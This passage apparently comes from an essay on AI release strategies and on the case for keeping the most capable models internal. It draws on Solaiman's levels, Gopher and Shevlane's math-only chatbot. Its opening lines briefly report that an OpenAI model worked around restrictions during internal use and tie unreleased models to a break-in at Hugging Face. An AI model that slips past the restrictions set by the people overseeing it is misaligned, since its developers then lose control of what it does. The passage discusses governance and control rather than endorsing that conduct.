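Anthropic's objection seems right, and OpenAI had already run into the problem when one of its models worked around restrictions during internal use. Staged release, structured access and Solaiman's levels mainly describe how a developer deals with outsiders. Unreleased models were also behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which started from an OpenAI evaluation.

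An internal-only model would sit beside Gopher at the fully closed end of the scale, but the two cases are not very alike. Gopher was a research project that DeepMind did not plan to sell. Anthropic and OpenAI could use an internal model to write code and do research, which would give them abilities nobody else had and make it harder for outsiders to check what the model was doing. Solaiman counts this concentration of power as the main drawback of closure. The employees who spoke to Mills had a related worry, that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

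Some people favor a compromise in which the most capable models stay inside the companies and outsiders benefit through products for business, science or mathematics. This is close to Shevlane's chatbot that answers only mathematics questions, with a much stronger model behind it. This arrangement would limit what customers could ask for, but it would not settle whether the company could control the model.
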